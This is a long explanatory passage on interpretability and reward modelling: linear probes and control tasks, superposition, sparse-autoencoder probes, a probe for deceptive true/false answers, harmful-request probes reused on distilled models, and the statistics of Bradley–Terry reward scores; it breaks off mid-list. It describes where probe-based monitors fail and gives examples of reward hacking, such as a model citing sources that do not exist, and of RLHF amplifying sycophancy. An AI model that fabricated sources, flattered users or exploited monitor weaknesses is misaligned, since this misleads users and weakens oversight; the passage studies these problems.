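Even high accuracy can be misleading, because a probe can score well by memorising which label goes with which word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check called a control task, which gives each word a random label. Suppose a probe gets 97% of the real labels right and 90% of the random ones. The activations then identify individual words well enough for the probe to memorise most labels, so the 97% is weak evidence that the activations represent the concept.

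Researchers test whether a model uses what a probe can decode by changing the activations and observing the output. A test by Elazar and colleagues, described in the same paper, uses a linear probe to find the relevant direction and then removes that direction from the activations. If the direction is (1, 0), the activations (3, 1) become (0, 1). The rest of the model then runs on the altered activations. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) notes that in earlier studies of this kind, removing some decodable features did not change the model's behaviour.

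*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the mismatch in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at an object's position affected the predicted count, although a linear probe could recover little of the total from them. In the final layers, a probe could decode the count accurately from the same positions, but those activations no longer affected the answer, perhaps because the model had already moved the information elsewhere.

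A probe's purpose determines whether it must read information that the model uses. An operator who screens requests wants to classify the message, so the activations only need to contain the relevant information. A probe meant to show that a model is lying must read information the model used, because it supports a claim about why the model answered as it did.

### Three features in two activations

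A single activation often has no clear meaning because networks can store more features than they have neurons. This is called superposition. Suppose a layer has only two activations but has to represent three features of a message: a toxic chemical, schoolwork and a recipe. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

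The activations are the sum of the directions of whichever features are present.

| Features present | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1 | 0 |
| Schoolwork | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Chemical and schoolwork | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

The first activation rises with chemicals and falls with schoolwork or recipes, so no single name fits it. It still detects chemicals quite well, and a threshold of 0.25 gives the right answer in the first four rows. It fails when all three features are present, because the activations are then the same as for a message with none of them. Superposition works only if few features are present at a time.

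A probe on these two activations can't weight the three features independently. The three directions add up to zero, so the three features' effects on the logit also add up to zero, whatever weights the probe has. A probe that adds 2 for a chemical has to subtract a total of 2 for schoolwork and recipes, even if neither has anything to do with harm. An auditor who found that the probe subtracts for schoolwork might mistake this for a deliberate exemption for students.

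A real layer has much more room. Two random directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±0.016, so one feature barely disturbs the reading of another. If 100 other features are present and their disturbances have random signs, the total is still only about ±0.16. However, each feature is spread over thousands of activations, and each activation is part of many features.

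### Boolean rules recovered from the weights

Networks can also compute with shared neurons, and people have worked out how in small cases. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) starts from a network built by hand. The network detects that inputs $x_3$ and $x_6$ are both 1 by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3+x_6-1)$ on two neurons, 4 and 10. Other pairs of inputs have their own sets of neurons. Adler and colleagues call these sets codes. Codes can overlap, but spreading a signal over several neurons limits the damage from an overlap at any one of them.

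To see whether training produces similar codes, the researchers trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons on 30,000 examples. The correct output was "true" if both inputs in at least one of eight pairs, such as $x_3$ and $x_{11}$, were 1. The trained weights looked like noise. The researchers then put the weight columns for paired inputs side by side and kept only the neurons with positive output weights. Each of these neurons had almost identical weights for the two inputs in a pair.

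The code for $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ consists of positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Neuron 4 is also in the codes of three other pairs, so it responds to $x_3$ with $x_4$, which are not a pair, much as it does to $x_3$ with $x_{11}$. The network still distinguishes the two cases because $x_3$ and $x_4$ share only neurons 0 and 4, while the real pair shares six. Neuron 3, which has a negative output weight, also responds strongly to $x_3$ with $x_4$ and cancels much of the remaining positive output.

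The team could use this pattern to recover a rule without running the network. They took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each input with the one whose column of weights correlated most closely with its own. They tried this on ten random rules for each network size and amount of training data. When the network had learned its rule well, the matching was almost always completely right.

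These networks don't show superposition in the strict sense, because eight pairs would fit on 16 neurons without any sharing. Training produced shared neurons anyway. Adler and colleagues suggest that many more arrangements have overlapping codes than separate ones, so training is more likely to end up in one that overlaps. In a further experiment, where each condition had four inputs, errors began when there were about as many conditions as neurons.

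A rough count explains why. About half of the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of the input weights on each of those are positive. With $j$ neurons, $\ell$ inputs and $k$ conditions, each condition therefore gets about

$$\frac{j}{2}\cdot\frac{\ell}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4k} = \frac{j\ell}{16k}$$

neurons on which all four of its weights are positive. For 32 of each, that is 2, and the networks started to make mistakes when the average fell below about this number.

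Codes can also explain a network's behavior incompletely. Another network had to detect four consecutive ones in a string of 128 bits. Using only the codes and the activations of the neurons with positive output weights, the researchers identified the exact positions of the runs in 82.6% of cases. When they used this method to detect whether a string contained a run, it had a false-alarm rate of 6.8% and a miss rate of 7.7%, compared with 0.7% and 1.7% for the network itself.

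The decoding succeeded partly because each column of the weight matrix corresponded to a known input and the researchers knew what kind of rule to expect. Neither is true of a probe on a language model's middle layer, whose inputs come from many layers of shared neurons.

### Rewriting a probe's input with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the sharing. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites the activations $a$ as a sum of a few of them, with strengths $f_i$ that are mostly zero:

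$$a \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w\cdot a + b \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

A probe with weights $w$ is thus a weighted sum of dictionary features, where feature $i$ has weight $w\cdot d_i$. In the two-activation example, a probe with weights (1, 0) has a weight of 1 for chemicals and −0.5 for each of the other features. The −0.5 weights are side effects that were not apparent from the raw weights.

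The features come without names, so a language model usually looks at text that strongly activates a feature and writes a short description of the feature. In one experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), one feature's description was "mentions of living rooms" and another's was "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Such a description is a guess based on examples, and the feature may also respond to other things.

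The rewriting is also approximate. In the small example, suppose the autoencoder takes the dot product of the activations with each direction and sets negative results to zero. This recovers a feature exactly when it is the only one present. But when a chemical and schoolwork are both present, each gets a strength of 0.5 instead of 1, so half of the signal is missing. Real autoencoders also leave out part of the activations, and a probe may depend on the missing part.

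### Probes trained on dictionary features

A developer can also train a new probe directly on the features instead of translating an existing one. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. Most experiments used Gemma-2-9B, with dictionaries of 16,000 to a million features.

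Features are computed from activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack. They can only make useful information easier to find, which should help most when training data are scarce or poor. The study therefore tested training sets as small as two examples, uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

The comparison imitated a developer choosing among several methods. For each task, the team picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data, first choosing from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus the autoencoder probes. With plenty of balanced data, the team picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding the probes brought no meaningful gain when data were scarce or classes were uneven. With wrong labels, validation data can't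 guide the choice, so the team compared the probes directly with ordinary logistic regression and again found no advantage.

On eight tasks with shifted test data, the autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. For one task, the team trained probes to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested them on sentences in a different language. Choosing a feature by its description helped slightly here. A language model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions sounded, and a probe with only the top one, mentions of living rooms, scored 0.024 higher in AUC on the shifted data than a probe with all eight. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

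The results provide little evidence about whether a person understands a probe better when its inputs have names. An auditor might accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for 16 inputs with descriptions. But Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simple methods without an autoencoder could do many of the interpretive tasks they tried, such as finding spurious correlations and faulty datasets.

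Later work has not overturned the main finding. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that the apparent benefit of combining features from several tokens shrank once Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes an attention step to weight the tokens. It also covers more favourable studies and argues that they needn't contradict this one, because they used different features, classifiers and baselines.

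### A truth probe broken into features

Dictionary features also let researchers compare what a probe responds to with what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUC of 0.98. The model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The team ranked 16,384 features by the size of their weight in the probe, $|w\cdot d_i|$, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, compared with the two to three expected by chance.

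They then removed 16 features at a time from the activations and counted how many answers changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Largest weights in the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Model's answer most sensitive to them | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

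The features with the largest weights were a poor guide to the model's behaviour. A large weight has little effect if the feature is rarely active, so the team chose the features in the top row by combining weight and activity. Removing them changed almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1%. This suggests that the probe did pick up something the model used.

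Features can also affect a model's answers without explaining its deception. In a run with 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Those features push the model towards answering "True", and removing them didn't make it honest. The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder, with a normalised squared reconstruction error of 0.21.

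Tiwari and colleagues had planned to include a probe trained by logistic regression, the usual method for monitors, but dropped it because its most heavily weighted features depended on how strongly they penalized large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% across penalty strengths. But of the 30 most heavily weighted features in the probe fitted without a penalty, about 23 remained in the top 30 with the mildest penalty and about four with the strongest. Explanations based on the weights would therefore have differed greatly between probes that gave nearly the same verdicts.

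### Reusing a probe on a successor model

If similar probes can have different weights, the same weights might also keep working when the activations change. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with probes that detect harmful requests. He trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its own model R1.

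The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. For instance, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and its unsafe counterpart asks about killing a person. The probe was a logistic regression on one layer's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens. Tsatsos always tested it on types of prompt he had left out of its training.

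He also measured how far the successor's "safety direction" had turned. This is the direction from the average activations of safe prompts to those of unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Distilled model: change in AUC | Distilled model: rotation | Chat model: change in AUC | Chat model: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
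| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

Accuracy barely changed, and the size of the rotation didn't predict how much it changed. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer per model instead of choosing one for each test, the largest loss was 0.019. On separate prompts from OR-Bench, a collection for studying unnecessary refusals, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The XSTest intervals are wide enough to include a loss of a few hundredths, and Tsatsos warns that they understate the uncertainty because the test rounds shared most of their training prompts.

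A probe's output changes only when activations move along its weights, so a 30-degree rotation in the difference between the average unsafe and safe prompt can have little or no effect on it. Suppose a probe uses only the first of two activations, and the difference changes from (2, 0) in the base model to (2, 1.15) in the successor. This is a 30-degree rotation, but the gap in the probe's output stays the same. If the difference had rotated without growing, to (1.73, 1), the probe would have kept 87% of the gap, because the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87.

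On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the cosines. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probes' scores, though this is tentative with only four models. The rotation wasn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts.

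### Danger or the appearance of danger

A probe that keeps working when the model changes may still respond to something other than what it is meant to detect. Tsatsos compared his probes with classifiers that received only the text of the prompt. The best of these counted short sequences of characters and reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, whose prompts are designed to defeat keyword matching. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on average, so they detected something that simple counts didn't.

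On OR-Bench, much of that advantage disappeared. The set has 655 prompts that its moderation process judged toxic and 1,319 that it judged benign even though they sound harmful. Tsatsos added 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The text classifier separated the toxic prompts from the harmful-sounding benign ones with an AUC of 0.640.

| Base model | Probe's AUC | Toxic prompts flagged (%) | Harmful-sounding benign prompts flagged (%) | Toxic prompts flagged at the XSTest threshold (%) |
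|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 67 | 29 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 59 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 70 | 42 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 81 | 29 | 34 |

The percentages in the two middle columns use a probability threshold of 0.5. The Llama probe flagged about 460 benign prompts and only about 390 toxic ones. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. If Tsatsos had used those as his only harmless examples, every probe would have looked excellent, with an AUC of at least 0.944.

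For the last column, he set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On OR-Bench, the same thresholds caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts, because those prompts scored lower than the unsafe ones in XSTest.

Changing the model also shifted the probes' scores. The base probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts, but 38% to 68% when Tsatsos applied them to the distilled models. The AUC hardly changed, so scores probably rose for both toxic and benign prompts. A reused probe can therefore rank prompts about as well as before and still need a new threshold.

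The results suggest that the probes respond partly to how harmful a request sounds. Tsatsos cites a study by Wang and colleagues, which found that other probes relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions and did no better than word counts. He trained each of his own probes on only 450 prompts, and OR-Bench's labels come from automated-style moderation rather than a settled standard of harm. He also didn't test whether the models use the safety direction, so a probe's success here is evidence only about decoding.

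### How much of the readability is in the names

The toy decision tree was readable partly because its two inputs had names. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that models people consider readable owe most of their readability to such names. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet and therefore slippery. If random strings replace the words, the diagram is no longer clear, even though the calculations stay the same.

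The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either reading. Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world. By that definition, checking that a node labelled "tree" tracks trees is as hard as checking the same claim about a neuron. He even sees an advantage in neural networks, because their neurons don't come with names that could give people false confidence.

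One objection in the discussion under the post is that a probabilistic model with five unlabelled numbers is plainly easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem. If the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is readable, and the difference hardly matters. On this view, the post's title goes too far, although large probabilistic models can be as unreadable as networks.

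A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, offered small decision trees as a counterexample, citing Osbert Bastani's work on trees that approximate other models. The tree turned out to imitate a random forest, but the researcher pointed to a second paper that uses trees to imitate neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Others doubted that a tree imitating GPT-3 would be readable. They also noted that following a decision through a tree doesn't establish that the labels in its boxes match the world. TREPAN's short trees for heart disease also depend on their labels matching the world. They make sense because each medical measurement had a meaning before training began.

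That last point also weakens Wentworth's argument, because some labels are reliable by construction. As another commenter observed, "season" can come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. A monitor's input could likewise be the number of words in a message that appear on a list of toxic chemicals. The monitor's designers know what that number means because they defined it, but they have to infer what a probe's activation or an autoencoder's feature means from how it behaves, which leaves much more room for error. Wentworth replied that even in large programs written by people, variables gradually stop matching their names, but he agreed that the problem is much more severe when a computer generates the system.

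Part of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretable. A commenter called a tree detector that looks for green pixels interpretable, since anyone can predict that it will fail in autumn. Wentworth called it uninterpretable, because reading it as a tree detector is a mistake. Both could agree that it is interpretable as a "green-pixel detector". Tsatsos's probes flagged benign prompts and need a similar correction. An operator would have known to expect those flags if the probes had been labeled "sounds harmful" instead of "harmful".

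## What a reward score says about preferences

A reward model learns from labellers' choices between two answers, whereas a monitor learns from labels such as "harmful". The only probability a reward model's scores can give is therefore that of a labeller choosing one answer over the other.

### From choices to log-odds

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a labeller prefers A as

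$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

Write $d$ for the difference $r_A - r_B$. If the labeller chooses A, the training loss is $-\ln\sigma(d)$. If the labeller chooses B, it is $-\ln\sigma(-d)$, which equals $-\ln(1-\sigma(d))$. With $y = 1$ for a choice of A and $y = 0$ for a choice of B, one formula covers both cases:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,y\ln\sigma(d) + (1-y)\ln(1-\sigma(d))\,\big].$$

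This is the cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier that takes a pair of answers as input and has $d$ as its logit, so the theorem on cross-entropy applies. If a share $q$ of labellers prefers A, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = q$, so the difference between the scores estimates the log-odds $\ln(q/(1-q))$. A difference of 2 means that about 88% of labellers prefer A, and a difference of 4 means about 98%.

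The difference between the scores of answers A and B measures how consistently labellers choose A over B, not how much better A is. Correcting a spelling mistake and correcting a lethal dose can produce the same difference, because nearly everyone prefers the corrected answer in both cases. If the choice is unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so it has no minimum. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that one exists.

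### A score without a zero point

Adding 5 to both scores leaves their difference, the predicted probability and the loss unchanged. A score of 3 on its own therefore doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

This matters to developers who train several reward models and treat the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose one model scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 13 and 11. Both models score the first answer 2 points higher, so they represent the same preference, but their scores for each answer differ by 10. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, therefore keeps scores centred near zero in some of its models by penalising the square of the two scores' sum.

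The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtracting 5 from the score of every answer about chemistry would leave the loss unchanged. So the comparisons can't establish that a cooking answer scoring 6 is better than a chemistry answer scoring −3.

*InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts, then compared each score with the answer's rank among the answers to that prompt. The relation between score and rank varied across prompts, so a fixed score cutoff would not select the same top fraction of answers for every prompt.

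*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that reward scores need an extra calibration step before they can be used to block unsafe answers. One option is to subtract the score of a fixed reference answer, such as a refusal. The result estimates the log-odds that a labeller prefers the answer over the refusal, provided the training data include such comparisons. Even then, an answer can beat a refusal much more easily when the prompt asks for a recipe than when it asks about poisons.

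The scale of the scores is also a convention. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) divides the difference between two scores by a temperature $\beta$ before applying the sigmoid. Multiplying every score and $\beta$ by 3 gives the same probabilities. A difference of 2 gives a preference probability of 88% only when $\beta$ is 1, as in the standard loss for language models.

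### Preferences that no scores can match

With two answers, some difference in scores can match any split between labellers. With three, the differences have to be consistent with one another, and real preferences may not be. Suppose three equally large groups of labellers rank answers A, B and C as follows:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
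| One third | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of labellers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Even if each labeller is consistent, the group's preferences form a cycle. Reward scores that matched these preferences would have to satisfy $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for the true probabilities, and more data would not reduce this difference.

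Scores can fail to fit labellers' preferences even when those preferences contain no cycle. If 88% of labellers prefer A to B and 88% prefer B to C, the score differences are about 2 each, so the difference between A and C must be about 4, and the model predicts that 98% prefer A to C. If the true share is 90%, no set of scores fits all three pairs.

A network that takes both answers as input and outputs a probability directly could represent all of these preferences, but it would not score a single answer on its own, which most methods for training language models require.

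### Labellers who disagree

Suppose half of the labellers strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. The votes split evenly, so the fitted difference is zero. It is also zero if every labeller is indifferent and picks at random. If each labeller votes only once, the votes on this pair don't show whether the labellers are divided or indifferent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat this as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant benefits each low-income student by 10 units and annoys everyone else by 1 unit. If 80% of users have high incomes, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of the votes go against mentioning it, so the answer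 that does scores 1.39 lower.

With more than two answers, the fitted scores may not follow the majority preference on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each candidate by the average share of voters who prefer it to each alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a network that can give each answer any score.

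The reason is visible in the slope of the loss, which for each pair is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum these slopes cancel for every answer $i$, so

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j) = \sum_{j\neq i} q_{ij},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the share of labellers who prefer $i$ to $j$. Adding $\sigma(r_i-r_i) = 0.5$ to both sides makes the left side the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every answer. A higher score therefore goes with a higher total on the right, and dividing that total by the number of alternatives gives the average share.

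For example, suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two answers, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Actual share (%) | Share predicted by the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60 | 42 |
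| A preferred to C | 60 | 78 |
| B preferred to C | 100 | 82 |

B scores higher than A even though most labellers prefer A, because B is everyone's first or second choice. Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best falsely ranked B last, B's average would fall from 70% to 40% and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, reward scores rank answers by their average benefit if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. In general, though, no method can recover that ranking from comparisons alone.

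They also studied a dataset in which half of the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without labels to show the reward model which criterion applied. For a set of jailbreak prompts, they counted how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

| Training data and method | Harmful answer scores higher (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
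| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both, standard | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, distribution of scores, low end used | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The model in the bottom row outputs a probability for each of several possible scores and ranks answers by the first percentile of that distribution. This penalises answers that score well by one standard and badly by the other. When the researchers ranked by the average instead, the harmful answer scored higher in 32.1% of cases, more often than with the standard model. The improvement therefore depended on ranking by a low percentile as well as on representing the disagreement between standards.

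Disagreement between labellers is common in ordinary data too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Differences of taste, such as how long an answer should be, accounted for much of the disagreement.

Developers often replace the individual votes with the majority choice, which changes the probability that the model estimates. If 70% of labellers prefer A, a majority of three randomly chosen labellers prefers A in 78% of cases. A model trained on such majorities correctly learns a score difference of 1.29, but someone who reads that difference as the probability that a single labeller prefers A will overestimate how many labellers do.

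### When training changes the answers

The probability reading is also reliable only if new pairs resemble those in the training data. Optimising a language model against the scores makes this less likely because it changes which answers the model writes.

Suppose labellers prefer answers with citations in 88% of comparisons because those answers are usually more accurate. The reward model learns to add 2 to the score of an answer with citations. The language model then learns to cite something in every answer, including sources that don't exist. The reward model still adds 2, but citations are no longer evidence of accuracy, so the difference in scores no longer estimates which answer labellers would choose if they checked the sources. *RewardUQ* calls the general problem reward hacking, in which a language model exploits flaws in the scores instead of satisfying human preferences.

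Even a correct fit can become outdated, because Borda count depends on the alternatives. In the example with the 60–40 split, B scored above A partly because B always beat C. If training stops the language model from writing answers like C, only A and B remain. A new fit would put A ahead by 0.41, which matches the 60% who prefer it, but the old scores still rank B higher. Bewley and colleagues address this by alternating between training and collecting new comparisons.

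### How well calibrated the preferences are

*RewardUQ* measured the expected calibration error of preference probabilities on RewardBench, a public test set. It counted every pair in both orders, because if the preferred answer always came first, the observed share of pairs in which the first answer was preferred would be 100% at every predicted probability, and even a calibrated model would look badly miscalibrated.

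The calibration error was typically below 10% for reward models built on networks with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers chose training settings partly by requiring an error of at most 5% on validation data, so a developer who ignores calibration would probably get a larger error. The smaller networks gave many probabilities near 50% and tended to be slightly overconfident when they gave more extreme ones.

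In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested existing reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four answers and one is correct. A softmax turns the four scores into each answer's probability of being best. An answer that scores 2 gets about 71% against three answers that score 0, but would get about 88% against just one of them.

Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in mathematics because a small error can make an answer completely wrong.

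These results are limited evidence about preferences because the test compares the probabilities with the benchmark's correct answer, not with the share of labellers who would choose it. The paper's appendix also prints the formula with raw scores instead of their exponentials. If the calculation used that formula, the reported errors would depend partly on an arbitrary constant. For example, scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 would give the top answer a probability of 100%, and adding 5 to every score would lower it to 32%.

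An average calibration error also doesn't measure whether the model can identify a divisive pair. Zhang and colleagues recorded the probability that each reward model gave to the answer it scored higher.

| Reward model | Test data | Labellers agree | Most labellers call it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Trained on majority choices | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
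| Trained on all individual choices | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Trained on majority choices | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Trained on all individual choices | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The probability of the higher-scoring answer can't fall below 0.5, so even small random errors push the averages for ties above 0.5, but an average of 0.76 is high for answers that most labellers consider equally good. When labellers disagreed about which answer was better, the models favoured one answer about as strongly as when labellers agreed, even after training on all the individual choices. A large difference in scores is therefore weak evidence that labellers agree.

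### Whether a good ordering is enough

Poor calibration may not matter if a developer only needs to know which answer is better. For example, a developer can generate several answers and use a reward model to select the one with the highest score. That choice depends only on the order of the scores, so temperature, zero point and calibration don't affect it.

The order in which a reward model ranks answers is only moderately reliable. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human choices, leaving out ties. A proprietary model picked the human favourite in 72% to 88% of pairs, depending on the subject, and a public one in 57% to 71%. The 57% result, from 195 pairs of coding answers, is hard to distinguish from guessing.

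Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a language model against these scores, also depends on the distances between them. Developers normally penalise the language model for drifting from its original behaviour. If $\lambda$ is the strength of this penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of writing answer $y$ before and after training. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the trained model writes them in the ratio 88 to 12, the same as the labellers' preferences. If the reward model exaggerates the difference to 4, the ratio becomes 98 to 2, although the order is the same.

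Developers often use a much smaller $\lambda$. *RewardUQ* tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 in a related training method. At 0.1, a preference probability of 0.76 would make one of two equally likely answers about 100,000 times as likely as the other. If labellers consider the answers tied, the reward model has no correct order to learn, and both answers would stay in use only if their rewards were nearly equal.

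A group of answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score than the alternatives. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this can happen with answers that agree with the user. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers score 3, the other 5% score −100, and all other answers score 0. A randomly chosen agreeing answer then wins about 90% of comparisons against the others, but agreeing answers average −2.15.

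If the worst answers scored −6 instead of −100, the order would be the same and the predicted win rate would change by about a hundredth of a percentage point. But the average would rise to 2.55, so training on the average score would encourage agreement instead of discouraging it. Comparisons provide almost no information about how far below the others a very bad answer should score, even though that distance can determine what the language model learns.

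*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that reward models should capture how much better one answer is than another, as well as which is better. *WildReward* (2026) takes a simpler approach and rescales the differences between scores after training. It uses Platt scaling, which multiplies each difference by one fitted number, adds another and applies a sigmoid. The researchers fitted both numbers on half of a benchmark and tested calibration on the other half.

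Scaling all reward differences by the same factor, like temperature scaling for monitors, can't distinguish cases where labellers agree from cases where they are divided. Halving every difference would lower the predicted probability from 0.76 to 0.64 for a tie, but also from 0.84 to 0.70 for an agreed preference. To separate the two cases, the reward model needs information about how individual labellers voted and has to learn which properties of an answer divide them.

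## Reward models built from trees or named features

An ordinary reward model scores an answer with a single number and gives no reasons. A developer who wants reasons can restrict the model's form before training, so that every score comes from a short set of rules or a sum of named properties. People can then read the reward model itself, rather than a simplified imitation of a separate network that might be inaccurate. Much of the early work used simulated vehicles and games, where labellers compare two recordings of behaviour instead of two written answers.

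### Growing a reward tree from comparisons

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced the reward tree, a decision tree with a reward at each leaf. A trajectory is a recorded series of timesteps, each described by features such as altitude or distance to a goal. The tree sends each timestep to a leaf and gives it that leaf's reward, and the trajectory's return is the sum of these rewards. The difference between two returns predicts which trajectory a labeller prefers, just as the difference between two scores predicts which written answer a labeller prefers.

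An optimiser can't adjust such a tree in small steps, because a slightly different threshold either leaves a timestep in the same leaf or moves it to another one. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, therefore build the tree in four stages:

1. Estimate a return for each whole trajectory from the labellers' choices alone, ignoring what happens in it.
2. Divide each return equally among the trajectory's timesteps, and set a leaf's reward to the average over the timesteps that reach it.
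3. Grow the tree by repeatedly adding the test that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences.
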